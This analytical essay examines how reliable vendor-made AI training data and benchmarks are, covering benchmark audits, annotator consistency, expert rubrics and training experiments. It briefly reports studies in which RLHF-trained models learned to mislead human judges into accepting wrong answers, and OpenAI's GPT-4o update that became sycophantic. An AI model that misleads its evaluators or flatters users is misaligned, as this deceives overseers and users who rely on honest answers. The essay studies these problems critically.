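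FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited part of Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own agent and independent specialists to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, another LessWrong post, quotes FutureHouse's more exact figure for the contradicted answers, which is 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points.

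This result is weak evidence about the exam as a whole. Twenty-nine percent of 321 questions is about 93, less than 4% of the exam, and subjects such as mathematics may have a very different error rate. The margin of 3.7 points also looks too narrow, since the usual formula gives about 5 points for a sample of 321. Neither margin includes the larger uncertainty, which is whether the reviewers judged the literature correctly.

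A published paper can also be wrong, or address a slightly different question from the one in the exam. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter says that nobody has ever found a snakefly, a kind of insect, in New Zealand. According to a cited encyclopedia passage, people introduced snakeflies there, but they did not become established. An exam answer that depends on such a point may be defensible on one reading and wrong on another.

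According to a September 2025 update in the LessWrong post, the organisers responded to the audit by doing their own check and revising their paper. They reported an error rate of 18%, which they describe as the rate at which experts disagreed with the official answers on a health-focused subset. Under a different rule for counting disagreement, the rate on the same subset is 25%, not far below FutureHouse's figure. Their dispute with FutureHouse is therefore mostly about how common the errors are.

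FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* presented a revised version of the exam, with a separate set of disputed questions for others to work on. It reports that faults in the original exam distort models' scores and estimates of how well models judge their own certainty. If 29% of the answers in the chemistry and biology subset are wrong, a model that knew every right answer would score about 71% on it, and a model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers.

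### Press reports about delivered data

There is less evidence about data that vendors made for customers, and most of it comes from journalists. The best-documented case is Scale AI's work for Google. The business magazine Inc. obtained internal Scale documents about a program called Bulba Experts, which was meant to use specialists to train Google's AI. According to Futurism, the documents describe contributors flooding the program with "spam" at some point between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. Many of the people who submitted it still got paid.

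Another claim comes from an unnamed former contributor, who told Inc. that the program had "no authentication at the beginning". ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes this remark along with Scale's denial. Joe Osborne, a Scale spokesperson, called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company had safeguards to detect and remove spam "before anything goes to customers".

The documents and Osborne's denial do not necessarily conflict, because the documents are evidence that spam entered the program and the denial is about the data that left it. Neither gives an error rate for the data Google received. To settle the matter, Google would have to publish its own audit, or Scale would have to show how much spam its filters missed as well as how much they removed.

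If the former contributor is right about authentication, the first failure was in admission, since a test of expertise is useless if somebody else can do the work afterwards. Gold items and gibberish filters should then have exposed the worst contributors within a batch or two. The payments suggest that the checks caught these contributors late or that failing a check did not stop payment, but the published accounts do not show which.

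OpenAI's departure from Scale is weaker evidence about quality because it rests on a customer's stated opinion of what a vendor can do, without error rates. *OpenAI Ends Partnership with Scale AI Following Meta Deal* (ForkLog, citing Bloomberg) reports that in June 2025 an OpenAI representative said the company had been reducing its reliance on Scale before Meta's investment and wanted other suppliers for more complex models. Johnivan (2025), in *OpenAI Begins 'Phasing Out' Scale AI, but It's Not Because of Meta*, reports the same order of events. OpenAI would also have had an obvious commercial reason to leave a vendor that a competitor was about to half own.

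### How far the findings apply to ordinary orders

These cases do not show the typical error rate for vendor data, because auditors did not choose the two benchmarks at random. FutureHouse began its audit because its staff found the questions puzzling, and OpenAI had just found serious faults in a similar benchmark. A team that checks a dataset and finds little wrong with it also has less reason to publish, so the known audits probably overstate how bad vendor-made benchmarks are on average.

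The faults in the two benchmarks also come from using hidden software tests and from selecting items because AI models get them wrong. An order for 10,000 insurance comparisons involves neither, so the benchmarks' error rates are a poor guide to the error rate in preference comparisons.

These audits are more relevant to expert problems and reinforcement-learning environments, where demand has been moving. A vendor that sells coding environments needs automatic tests to determine when to reward an agent, and it may well reuse tests from existing projects. A vendor that sells expert problems may keep only those that current models fail, because the customer has little use for problems its model can already solve. That filter concentrated errors in Humanity's Last Exam, and it would do the same in training data, increasingly so as models improved.

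Other organizations' datasets have had similar faults despite careful human screening. For SWE-bench Verified, the older coding benchmark, OpenAI had three annotators rate each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that seemed free of major problems. When Aggarwal and Hu ran their two models on those 500 tasks, both flagged the tests as too strict in 23% of them.

To avoid relying on the models' opinion alone, Aggarwal and Hu tested that result on 2,186 failed solutions that AI agents had submitted for the flagged tasks. After a language model loosened the tests, 61% of the solutions passed. Loosened tests can also let bad solutions through, so they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and only 29% of the failed solutions passed those. The gap suggests that many of the rejected solutions were correct.

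Scale and OpenAI both paid people to read the tasks and tests before release, yet later reviewers judged at least a fifth of the tasks in each benchmark faulty. A vendor's account of several rounds of human review is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate for work of this kind, unless someone has also tried to solve a random sample of the tasks from the instructions alone. The lower rate for SWE-bench Verified does not show that OpenAI screens better than Scale, because the tasks differ in length and difficulty and the two models miss more faults in SWE-bench Pro.

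## Whether the checks measure agreement with guidelines or the value of an answer

The audits of SWE-bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam found mistakes that a careful enough reader could recognize, such as a test that contradicts its own task description. The label on the burst-pipe pair has a different fault, because it follows the guidelines perfectly but favours the long answer, which is probably less useful than the short one to the person with the burst pipe. The more labels like this there are, the less useful a vendor's quality figures are to a customer.

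### From passing a check to being the better answer

Every check compares a label with a reference, and somebody has to supply that reference.

| Check | What the label has to match | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold item | A fixed answer | Trusted annotators or the customer |
| Consensus | Other annotators' answers | People following the same guidelines |
| Review | A reviewer's judgment | People the vendor has promoted |
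| Model checker | A language model's verdict | Whoever wrote the guidelines and judged the calibration set |
| Batch audit | An auditor's judgment | Senior staff at the vendor, or the customer |

A label that passes a check matches its reference, but it identifies the answer that is more valuable to the person who asked only if the reference does too. Comparing the two cannot show whether the reference is right about this, so a vendor could improve its results on all five checks without making the labels any better for users.

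Labelbox treats the model's creator as the ultimate judge and says that labeling instructions capture the creator's point of view. It adds that preference comparisons often have no correct answer at the start, so the vendor has to create one, ideally by taking the annotators' consensus and having highly trusted people verify it. An annotator's later "accuracy" on those items measures how often they agree with the answer that earlier annotators chose and the trusted people approved.

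For a choice between two answers, the cost of an imperfect reference is easy to work out. Let a be the share of labels that match the reference, and b the share of items on which the reference favours the more valuable answer. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, a label favours the more valuable answer with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

where the second term covers labels that miss a bad reference and are right by accident. Each extra percentage point of agreement with the reference therefore adds 2b − 1 points of value. That is nearly a full point when the reference is almost always right, half a point when it is right on 75% of items, and nothing at 50%.

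Suppose the guidelines favour the less useful answer in 2,000 of the 10,000 insurance comparisons, and annotators follow the guidelines 98% of the time. The customer then receives 2,120 labels that favour the less useful answer, 1,960 because annotators followed the guidelines and 160 because they didn't. If better checks eliminated every departure from the guidelines, the total would only fall to 2,000. Rewriting the guidelines so that they favour the less useful answer in 1,000 comparisons would reduce it to 1,160, even if annotators still followed them 98% of the time.

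The gap is much smaller for factual work. If the customer instead asked annotators to copy the deductible from each of 10,000 policies, the reference would be the figure printed in the policy, which is also what the chatbot's users need. Almost any gain in agreement would then be a gain in value. The guidelines could still ask for the wrong figure, for example when a policy lists a separate deductible for storms. Anyone could find that mistake by reading the policy, but reading it wouldn't show whether a worried user needs four paragraphs or three sentences.

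### The case for checking against guidelines

A vendor could reply, with good reason, that guidelines state what the customer has decided it values, and that the customer often knows more than the annotator. For example, an insurance company may have received hundreds of complaints from people who learned only after a claim that mould had a separate limit. To that company, the long answer about the burst pipe is the useful one, and an annotator who prefers the short answer is guessing about users from a single example. If vendors let annotators follow their own idea of usefulness, they would replace the customer's judgment with that of whichever annotator opened the task.

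Developers also need consistency to learn anything from the labels. If half the annotators favor completeness and the other half favor brevity, the choices on pairs like this one split evenly, and the reward model gives both answers about the same score. The developer has paid for the labels without learning how either rule would affect its chatbot. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes the related argument that sound labeling methods can reduce the noise in disagreement, and that the remaining disagreement carries information worth using in training. On this view, a vendor should get annotators to apply the instructions consistently before anyone interprets their differences.

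Customers can revise their guidelines when they are unhappy with a model's performance. Labelbox says the ideal operation is highly precise and can adjust quickly to whatever the customer wants. It uses darts as an example: a player whose throws all land to the left is easier to correct than one whose throws land everywhere. It recommends measuring how fast accuracy improves over successive rounds of feedback. When annotators agree closely but miss the target, it advises the vendor to revisit the gold answers, have experts look for systematic bias and change the training materials.

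This reply shows that consistency is necessary, and that a customer may have good reasons for a rule that looks odd to an annotator. But it holds only if the customer notices when a rule is bad. When everyone follows a bad rule, the vendor's figures for gold scores, agreement and acceptance all stay high. The customer may also miss the problem if it judges the new chatbot by the same rule. Annotators who compare the old and new chatbots under the insurance guidelines will tend to choose the one that lists more policy conditions, and the customer will conclude that the training worked. Only evidence from outside the guidelines, such as what users do after reading the answer, can show that the rule is bad.

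### What raters reward

Even when guidelines name the right quality, annotators can also reward a different one that is easier to see. In 2019, many of the Scale AI annotators working for OpenAI picked the longest continuation instead of the most descriptive one.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of model answers and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. The first group's ratings reflected most kinds of error, but these raters gave too little weight to false statements. The researchers then told models to answer more or less assertively and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded confident. An annotator can therefore sincerely follow guidelines that put accuracy first, as the insurance company's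 do, and still choose an answer that only sounds more accurate.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages or solve programming problems, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each output was correct. Training made the models more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs.

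Both experiments used models that are now old and people working under tighter constraints than a well-paid expert would face. A specialist with an hour per problem should be harder to fool. But the time limits are close to those some annotators have described, and mistakes by better models can be more persuasive.

For writing, raters may reward polish. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) defines good writing largely by what it lacks: odd pet phrases, clichés, needless ornament and an overly sweet, polished tone. The language models it tested rated their own writing above work by Nobel Prize winners. A vendor that used such a model to check stories would therefore penalize annotators for choosing the better story. The paper also describes reward models trained specifically for writing quality, and reports that professional writers' judgments agree with the models' scores. This is encouraging for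 defenders of guidelines, because it suggests that experts can put at least part of what they value into a form a machine can apply. The reference judgments still have to come from people who know good writing, and a general-purpose model not trained for the task is a poor substitute.

### Whether annotators have a preference to report

Annotators who reward confidence or polish are at least responding to something in the answer, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators sometimes have no preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially unrelated answers. Many people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Others form one on the spot from whatever the question brings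 to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two existing AI datasets. In PRISM, people held conversations with chatbots and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers searched both datasets for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

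The PRISM rate is hard to interpret. The person had scored the same answer twice in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In nearly all the others, the question was the same but the answers were different, and someone may have good reason to give two answers different scores. The paper's appendix also reports a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, based on 43,933 pairs, and doesn't explain the difference.

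The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave identical answers from the same model to the same question scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers sorted these cases into four types.

| Type of response | Example and the scores one person gave | Cases | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: no real preference | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
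| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask the question differently |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeats the question: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

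It is useful to tell the types apart because they need different treatments. Someone who finds the Kanye West reply balanced on Monday and evasive on Friday is reacting to real features of it both times, so the scores contain some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. (In the reward-model formula, 75% corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 points.) The scores for the greeting contain no such information, and collecting more of them would not help.

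The researchers sorted the cases by their own judgment of whether anybody could care about the answer, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They also looked only at inconsistent scores, so they cannot say how common each type is among annotations in general. A customer that orders insurance comparisons can avoid the worst cases by leaving out greetings, but many of its answers will still be balanced from one point of view and evasive from another.

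PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that, in the researchers' view, asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

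Averaging over more annotators removes some of these effects but not others. For a pair about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted the group's ratings, and more annotators would only have measured that shift more precisely. However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and someone could reasonably find the version with the ignored alarms more worrying.

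### What changes when the inconsistent annotators leave

The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful in 18.6% of cases and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Both figures are larger than the effect of simply removing those annotators.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, removing either one moves the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

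Ghafouri and colleagues got majority verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each of the 150 requests in PluriHarms and calling the request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They compared the verdicts from all annotators with those from each half. The verdict changed for 17 requests when they used only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The published figure of 18.7% seems to add the two comparisons together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Removing only the less consistent half changed 17 verdicts, or about 11%. Some of those would probably change with any change of annotators, because opinion on them is nearly even. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts change when a random half of the annotators is removed.

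The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. The researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

(variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (variance expected among equally many of that person's ratings chosen at random).

A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how much the ratings varied, and a low ratio counts as consistent. But requests within a theme can differ a great deal. Suppose one annotator gives 90 to everything involving children, while another gives 95 to a predator's request and 5 to a parent's question about online safety. The second annotator is the better judge but has a high ratio, while the first has a ratio of zero. Someone who rates every request on a dangerous theme as dangerous will also have a high average, which could explain part of the −0.65 correlation the paper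 found between this ratio and average harm ratings.

A developer that kept only the "consistent" annotators would therefore train a stricter chatbot, but the data are not enough to tell whether it would be better. Ghafouri and colleagues say the effect of such filtering on reward models remains an open question. They found that the less consistent annotators differ systematically from the others, so the usual assumption that errors are random noise, scattered evenly around the same average, does not hold. They also found that age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a vendor cannot screen for it at recruitment and has to test people on the work.

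### Asking the same person twice

For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing annotators by showing them some of their earlier items again. The vendor repeats 5% to 8% of each person's work, preferably in a later session and always with at least 20 other items in between, so that the person is unlikely to remember the first answer. Each annotator needs at least 15 to 20 repeats.

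In one example, five annotators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label, which costs $5,000 in total. Having them relabel 5% of their items adds 500 labels and $250. Each annotator then has 100 repeats, enough for a useful estimate of their consistency. If an annotator repeats the same choice 82% of the time, 100 repeats measure that rate to within about 8 percentage points, while 15 repeats measure it only to within about 19.

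The cost is low only when a few annotators each do a lot of work. If 500 people labeled 20 items each, a 5% repeat rate would give each person one repeat. Giving everyone 15 repeats would take 7,500 extra labels and cost $3,750, three-quarters of the original budget. A vendor with a large, changing workforce could still use a few repeats per person to estimate the reliability of the whole project, or to find items on which many people change their minds, but not to score individuals.

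Repeating items can expose annotators who guess or have no preference, but not those who consistently judge the wrong quality. An annotator who always chooses the longer insurance answer will pass with a perfect score. So will an honest annotator who consistently applies a different understanding of the task from the customer's. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three have real preferences and apply them reliably. In the burst-pipe pair, the first would choose the long answer and the third the short one, and repeating the item would not reveal that they were answering different questions.

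To find such differences, the vendor has to learn how people read the instructions. The most thorough version of the researchers' scheme includes interviews with 10 to 20 annotators and statistical tests of whether an item works differently for different groups of people, and it roughly doubles the cost of annotation. More cheaply, a vendor can replace "helpful" with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and what the user should do next. It can also offer an "unsure" button without penalizing people who use it, since survey answers change a lot when people are allowed to say they don't know. Most comparison tasks force a choice, so annotators with no preference still produce labels that look like any others.

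Separate questions help only if somebody knows how much each one should count. An annotator can describe two answers well by marking the long insurance answer higher for completeness and the short one higher for practical advice, but the customer still has to decide which should rank higher overall.

### Surge AI's case against checklists and quick votes

Surge AI has publicly and bluntly argued that common measures of quality reward the wrong things. If someone asks for an eight-line poem about the moon, a checklist can be used to confirm that the result is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon. A dull poem that meets these requirements gets full marks, because the checklist omits rhythm, surprise and emotional weight, which are hard to turn into checklist items.

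Surge next criticizes EQ-Bench, a public ranking of creative writing graded by the AI model Claude 3.7. Surge says that its expert writers agreed with the grader as little as 43% of the time. For a choice between two answers, that is below the 50% expected by chance. But "as little as" suggests that 43% was the lowest of several results, and Surge does not say how many comparisons it covers. With 100 comparisons, random choices would produce agreement of 43% or less about one time in ten.

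Surge gives an example of the grader going wrong. A user asked for a short story in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown about moving from high school to college. One model's story had four metaphors in its first five sentences and ended years after college. Several expert judges unanimously preferred the other story, but the automatic grader strongly favoured the ornate one on originality, coherence, writing quality and several other criteria. The checklist contained the right objections, and the grader marked the story down for wordiness and "poetic overload", but more of the criteria favoured heavy use of metaphor.

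Surge AI's harshest criticism concerns LMArena, a website where people enter a question, compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Their votes produce a widely quoted ranking. In a December 2025 post titled "LMArena is a cancer on AI", Surge compares the site to a medical system that chooses doctors by popular vote. It says that users often look at the answers for only a few seconds, so they reward confident prose and attractive formatting and miss errors that take longer to find. In one story Surge describes, a character sits in a diner booth but later falls out of a nonexistent chair.

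These criticisms are plausible and fit the experiments on assertive answers, but Surge gives no data on how long LMArena's users take. Singh, Nan and colleagues have criticized how LMArena runs its ranking, but they say that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if it is done right. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* defends the platform's integrity and transparency against their criticism, but it discusses how the site selects and samples models and does not address whether its voters are careful.

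Surge's alternative for writing is a ranking called Hemingway-bench. Its judges are professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers from Surge's workforce. They compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, score each overall and on eight separate qualities, and explain their reasons. The first version used more than 5,000 comparisons. The requests include bedtime stories, emails to landlords, and poems in the style of the 1950s Beats.

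In an August 2026 version of Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,118 points, 43 more than second-placed Gemini 3.6 Flash. If Surge uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, Claude would win about 56% of its comparisons with Gemini. The margins of error for second to ninth place overlap, so the order of those models is uncertain.

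Having experts compare answers blind and without time pressure removes several of the faults that Surge finds elsewhere. The argument about references still applies, because the method replaces the crowd's taste with that of Surge's writers. Surge chose them partly for their high scores on its own platform, both for writing and for judging writing. It does not explain how it calculates those scores. If they depend on agreement with earlier judges, the writers will share a taste because of how Surge chose them. Surge's description of the method also omits an overall rate of agreement between the judges. The writers also assess answers to other people's requests, so a poet may find a wedding speech sentimental when the groom would have been delighted to give it.

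Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells the kind of evaluation it recommends, blind comparisons by expert raters. It tells customers that a preference result is only as trustworthy as the judgment behind it. Its blog describes work for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models appear in the ranking. If Surge's writers helped train some of those models, the same taste could have shaped both the training and the test. Blind comparison prevents judges from favouring a customer by name, but not from preferring a style that they or their colleagues taught.

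Surge still uses checklists. According to Surge AI, its experts wrote every prompt and rubric for AdvancedIF, a test of instruction-following that it built with Meta, and using those rubrics as rewards in training produced a 13% gain. This is consistent with the moon poem. A checklist can settle whether a poem has eight lines, so for instruction-following, agreement with the checklist closely tracks the value of an answer. An outside group could test the rest of Surge's case by asking the people who wrote the requests to choose between the answers blind, then comparing their choices with those of Surge's writers, LMArena's voters and an automatic grader.

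### Letting users judge

Users know what they wanted, but a vendor's annotators and Surge's writers cannot be sure. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose training models on users' choices between answers. ChatGPT already shows some users two answers to their question and asks which they prefer. The quality of these choices is hard to check, because a company cannot hide gold items among questions that users write themselves or ask users to judge the same pair again.

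Cai and Li suggest generating the two answers with two models, one stronger than the other. A careful user should choose the stronger model's answer more often than not, while a careless one should choose it about half the time. In their model, the probability of choosing the stronger model is

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model deserves to win and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 70% of the time and a half-attentive one 60%. The company estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices and trains only on the more attentive users' labels.

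This method needs a long record for each person. Someone who clicks at random still has a 6% chance of choosing the stronger model in at least 14 of 20 comparisons, and a fully attentive user does so only 61% of the time. The method also needs a value for μ from another source. If users choose the stronger model 60% of the time, they may be fully attentive to a small difference between the models (η = 1, μ = 0.6) or mostly inattentive to a large one (η = 0.2, μ = 1), and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone. Cai and Li propose that engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to settle this. Users are then again judged against an expert's opinion, and an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's short, plain answers will look careless.

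Even a user's sincere choice records only what the user liked at that moment. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and such feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

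The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI had relied on measures of approval and ended up with a model that was less useful to anyone who needed an honest opinion about a business plan or a medical worry.

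The clicks came from users rather than a vendor's annotators, and OpenAI did not separate their effect from the effect of the other changes, so the case is not evidence about the quality of vendor labels. It partly supports the defenders of guidelines, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. An annotator who followed that rule would have given the flattering answers lower ratings, even though users were giving them a thumbs-up.

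## Testing data by its effect on the model and its users

The developer that ordered the 10,000 insurance comparisons can also judge them by their effect on its chatbot and customers. It can train the chatbot on them and test it, or try to predict the gain before training. It can also ask professionals to judge the chatbot's answers, or track what happens to the customers who read them. Most of these methods cost more and take longer than another audit, but some can reveal faults in the guidelines.

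### Training with and without the data

To measure the effect of the new comparisons, the developer starts two training runs from the same copy of the model. One run includes the new comparisons, and the other replaces them with the same number of older ones so that both models get the same amount of training. Everything else stays the same, including the instructions each model receives during testing. The developer then asks both models questions that neither saw in training and compares their scores.

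The same design can compare two vendors. If both label the same pairs of answers under the same guidelines, any difference comes from the labels. If each vendor also writes the questions, the result reflects the quality of both the questions and the labels. The developer also has to decide whether to buy the same number of labels from each vendor, which tests how good each label is, or to spend the same amount on each, which tests value for money.

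Two training runs on identical data still end with slightly different scores because training involves chance. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the new data adds 1 point on average. With three runs using the new data and three without it, the margin of error is about 1.6 points, so the developer could easily miss the gain. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 16 runs of each kind, and few developers would repeat a large run 32 times. They can experiment on a small model instead, but data that improves a small model a lot may not improve a large one at all.

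A large training run also combines many datasets, and their effects overlap. With ten datasets, leaving out one at a time takes 11 runs, including one with all ten. But if two of the ten improve the same skill, removing either does little harm, so both look worthless. Testing every combination would reveal this but take 1,024 runs.

### Vendors' own training experiments

Surge AI has published two experiments of this kind. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated online shop for computer parts, where an AI agent handles customers' requests with 23 software tools. They trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times, and a language model checked every final answer against a rubric written by experts. The reward was the share of criteria the answer met.

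After GLM 4.6 was trained on the tasks for one pass, the share of held-out tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. The model also improved on three tests from other organizations, by 4.5 percentage points on calling software functions, 7.4 on retail customer service and 6.8 on long tasks with many tools. These smaller gains are better evidence than the first, because Surge's experts did not write those tests. They are still modest, since the test of long tasks has 108 items and 6.8 points is about seven of them.

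The held-out set had 150 tasks. If the model had tried each task once before and once after training, and the two results were unrelated, the 11-point gain would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Using the same tasks both times makes that margin smaller. The 36.76% score is also not comparable with Claude Opus 4.6's 30.8% on Surge's current benchmark. The held-out tasks were probably easier, since GLM 4.6 scored higher on them before training than the newer GLM-5 did on the benchmark (17.4%).

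In the second experiment, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on 1,000 requests. Each request had 10 to 40 criteria; one example is a request for a work schedule that has to satisfy many conditions. The average share of criteria the model met on held-out requests rose by 15.5 points, to within half a point of a model about 60 times its size that had not received this training. It also gained 8.4 points on the AdvancedIF test and 10.1 on MultiChallenge. The paper describes both tests as independently developed, but Surge's experts wrote AdvancedIF, so the gain on that test may partly reflect practice at meeting the same company's standards.

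A model can meet a higher share of criteria without producing many more usable answers. Suppose a request has 19 criteria, the median in Surge's set, and the model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability rises from 70% to 85.5%, the chance of meeting all 19 rises from 0.1% to 5%. Someone who needs every criterion met, as in a schedule without conflicts, would still have to correct about 95% of the answers.

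Both papers credit expert-written rubrics, but the gains above come from comparing a model before and after training. They are fairly good evidence that the model learns something from the data. To show that the experts were worth their price, Surge would have to train the same model on the same requests with cheaper rubrics, such as ones written by a language model.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. The researchers trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on rubrics from three sources. Rubrics from GPT-5 helped most with covering many points in a research task, Gemini's gave the best balance, and a set called "bootstrap" helped most with general reasoning. A customer comparing two vendors could get a similarly divided result, and would then have to decide which skill it needs. The paper also reports that models trained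 on 1,000 to 3,000 examples beat rivals trained on 16,000 to 90,000. That result is weaker evidence about the rubrics, because the rivals also differed in their training methods.

Vendors also publish customers' claims without describing a test. On its website, Surge AI quotes an unnamed director at a social media company who replaced a year's training data and saw "a 63% boost in model AUC". AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, from 0.5 for random ranking to 1 for perfect ranking. If the 63% is a relative increase, the old model scored at most 0.61, so the old data had taught it very little. Surge also says that an unnamed startup found Surge's datasets "2x more accurate" than those of the five biggest vendors. Unless this means half as many errors, the rivals' labels were right at most half the time. Either claim could be true, but neither shows how Surge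 compares with a competent rival.

### Predicting the gain before training

A good prediction would save the developer most of those training runs, and Scale AI says its dataset-level score provides one. It calculates the score from the questions, rubrics and reference answers, using language models, models trained for the purpose and simpler statistical rules. The score covers variety, phrasing, difficulty, redundancy, the risk of gaming and how closely the data matches reference sets. If a reference set contained real questions from policyholders, the comparison could flag an order full of legal phrases that no customer would type.

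Scale's post doesn't test the prediction. The 97% acceptance rate isn't a test either, since a lab can accept a dataset before training anything on it.

In principle, Scale could test the claim by scoring a number of datasets, training the same model on each, and comparing the scores with the measured gains. Ten datasets would be too few, because a correlation of 0.6 between score and gain would have a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the score could be nearly useless or very good. The score would also have to predict gains better than a trivial measure, such as the number of items.

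*RISED* (2026) tests a narrower prediction, that training in one environment helps more in another when their rubrics call for similar skills. The researchers trained a model in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and measured its improvement there and in other environments every 25 steps up to step 500. The 20 measurements in each of three held-out environments give 60 pairs of similarity and improvement, but these are much weaker evidence than 60 independent results because they all come from one source environment.

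Difficulty is especially hard to score in advance because it depends on the model. In the training method Surge used on GLM 4.6, the model learns from differences between its attempts at the same task. If graders mark each attempt simply as pass or fail and the model passes 25% of the time, a set of 16 attempts will include both passes and failures 99% of the time. If the model passes 1% or 99% of the time, only 15% of tasks will produce both, and the model learns nothing from the rest. A dataset that suited last year's model may therefore do little to improve this year's. Giving partial credit for each criterion reduces the problem, which is one reason Surge gives for writing long rubrics.

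None of Scale's measures covers whether the customer asked for the right thing, so the insurance comparisons could score well on all of them.

### Experts who judge finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a test of professional work with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task might call for a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation ranked complete pieces of work by AI models and people, without being told which came from a model. They judged the best model's work, from Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons.

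Expert grading is expensive. Each model completed each task three times, and three experts graded each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at the median wage for the occupation. At that rate, grading one model would cost about $170,000, although experts probably work faster on a task they already know.

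Experts also disagreed often, with two of them giving the same verdict 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they judged its version better in about 23% of cases. They rated its work bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human version. A win rate counts an ugly slide and a dangerous diagnosis as equal losses, so a customer should also record how serious each failure is.

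GDPval compares models, but a developer could use the same method to compare datasets by having experts judge answers from two models trained on different data. The developer would have to give both models the same instructions, because OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points just by telling it to check its formatting and avoid padding. If one model's true win rate is 55%, the developer would need about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an hour each, those would take one expert nearly 20 weeks.

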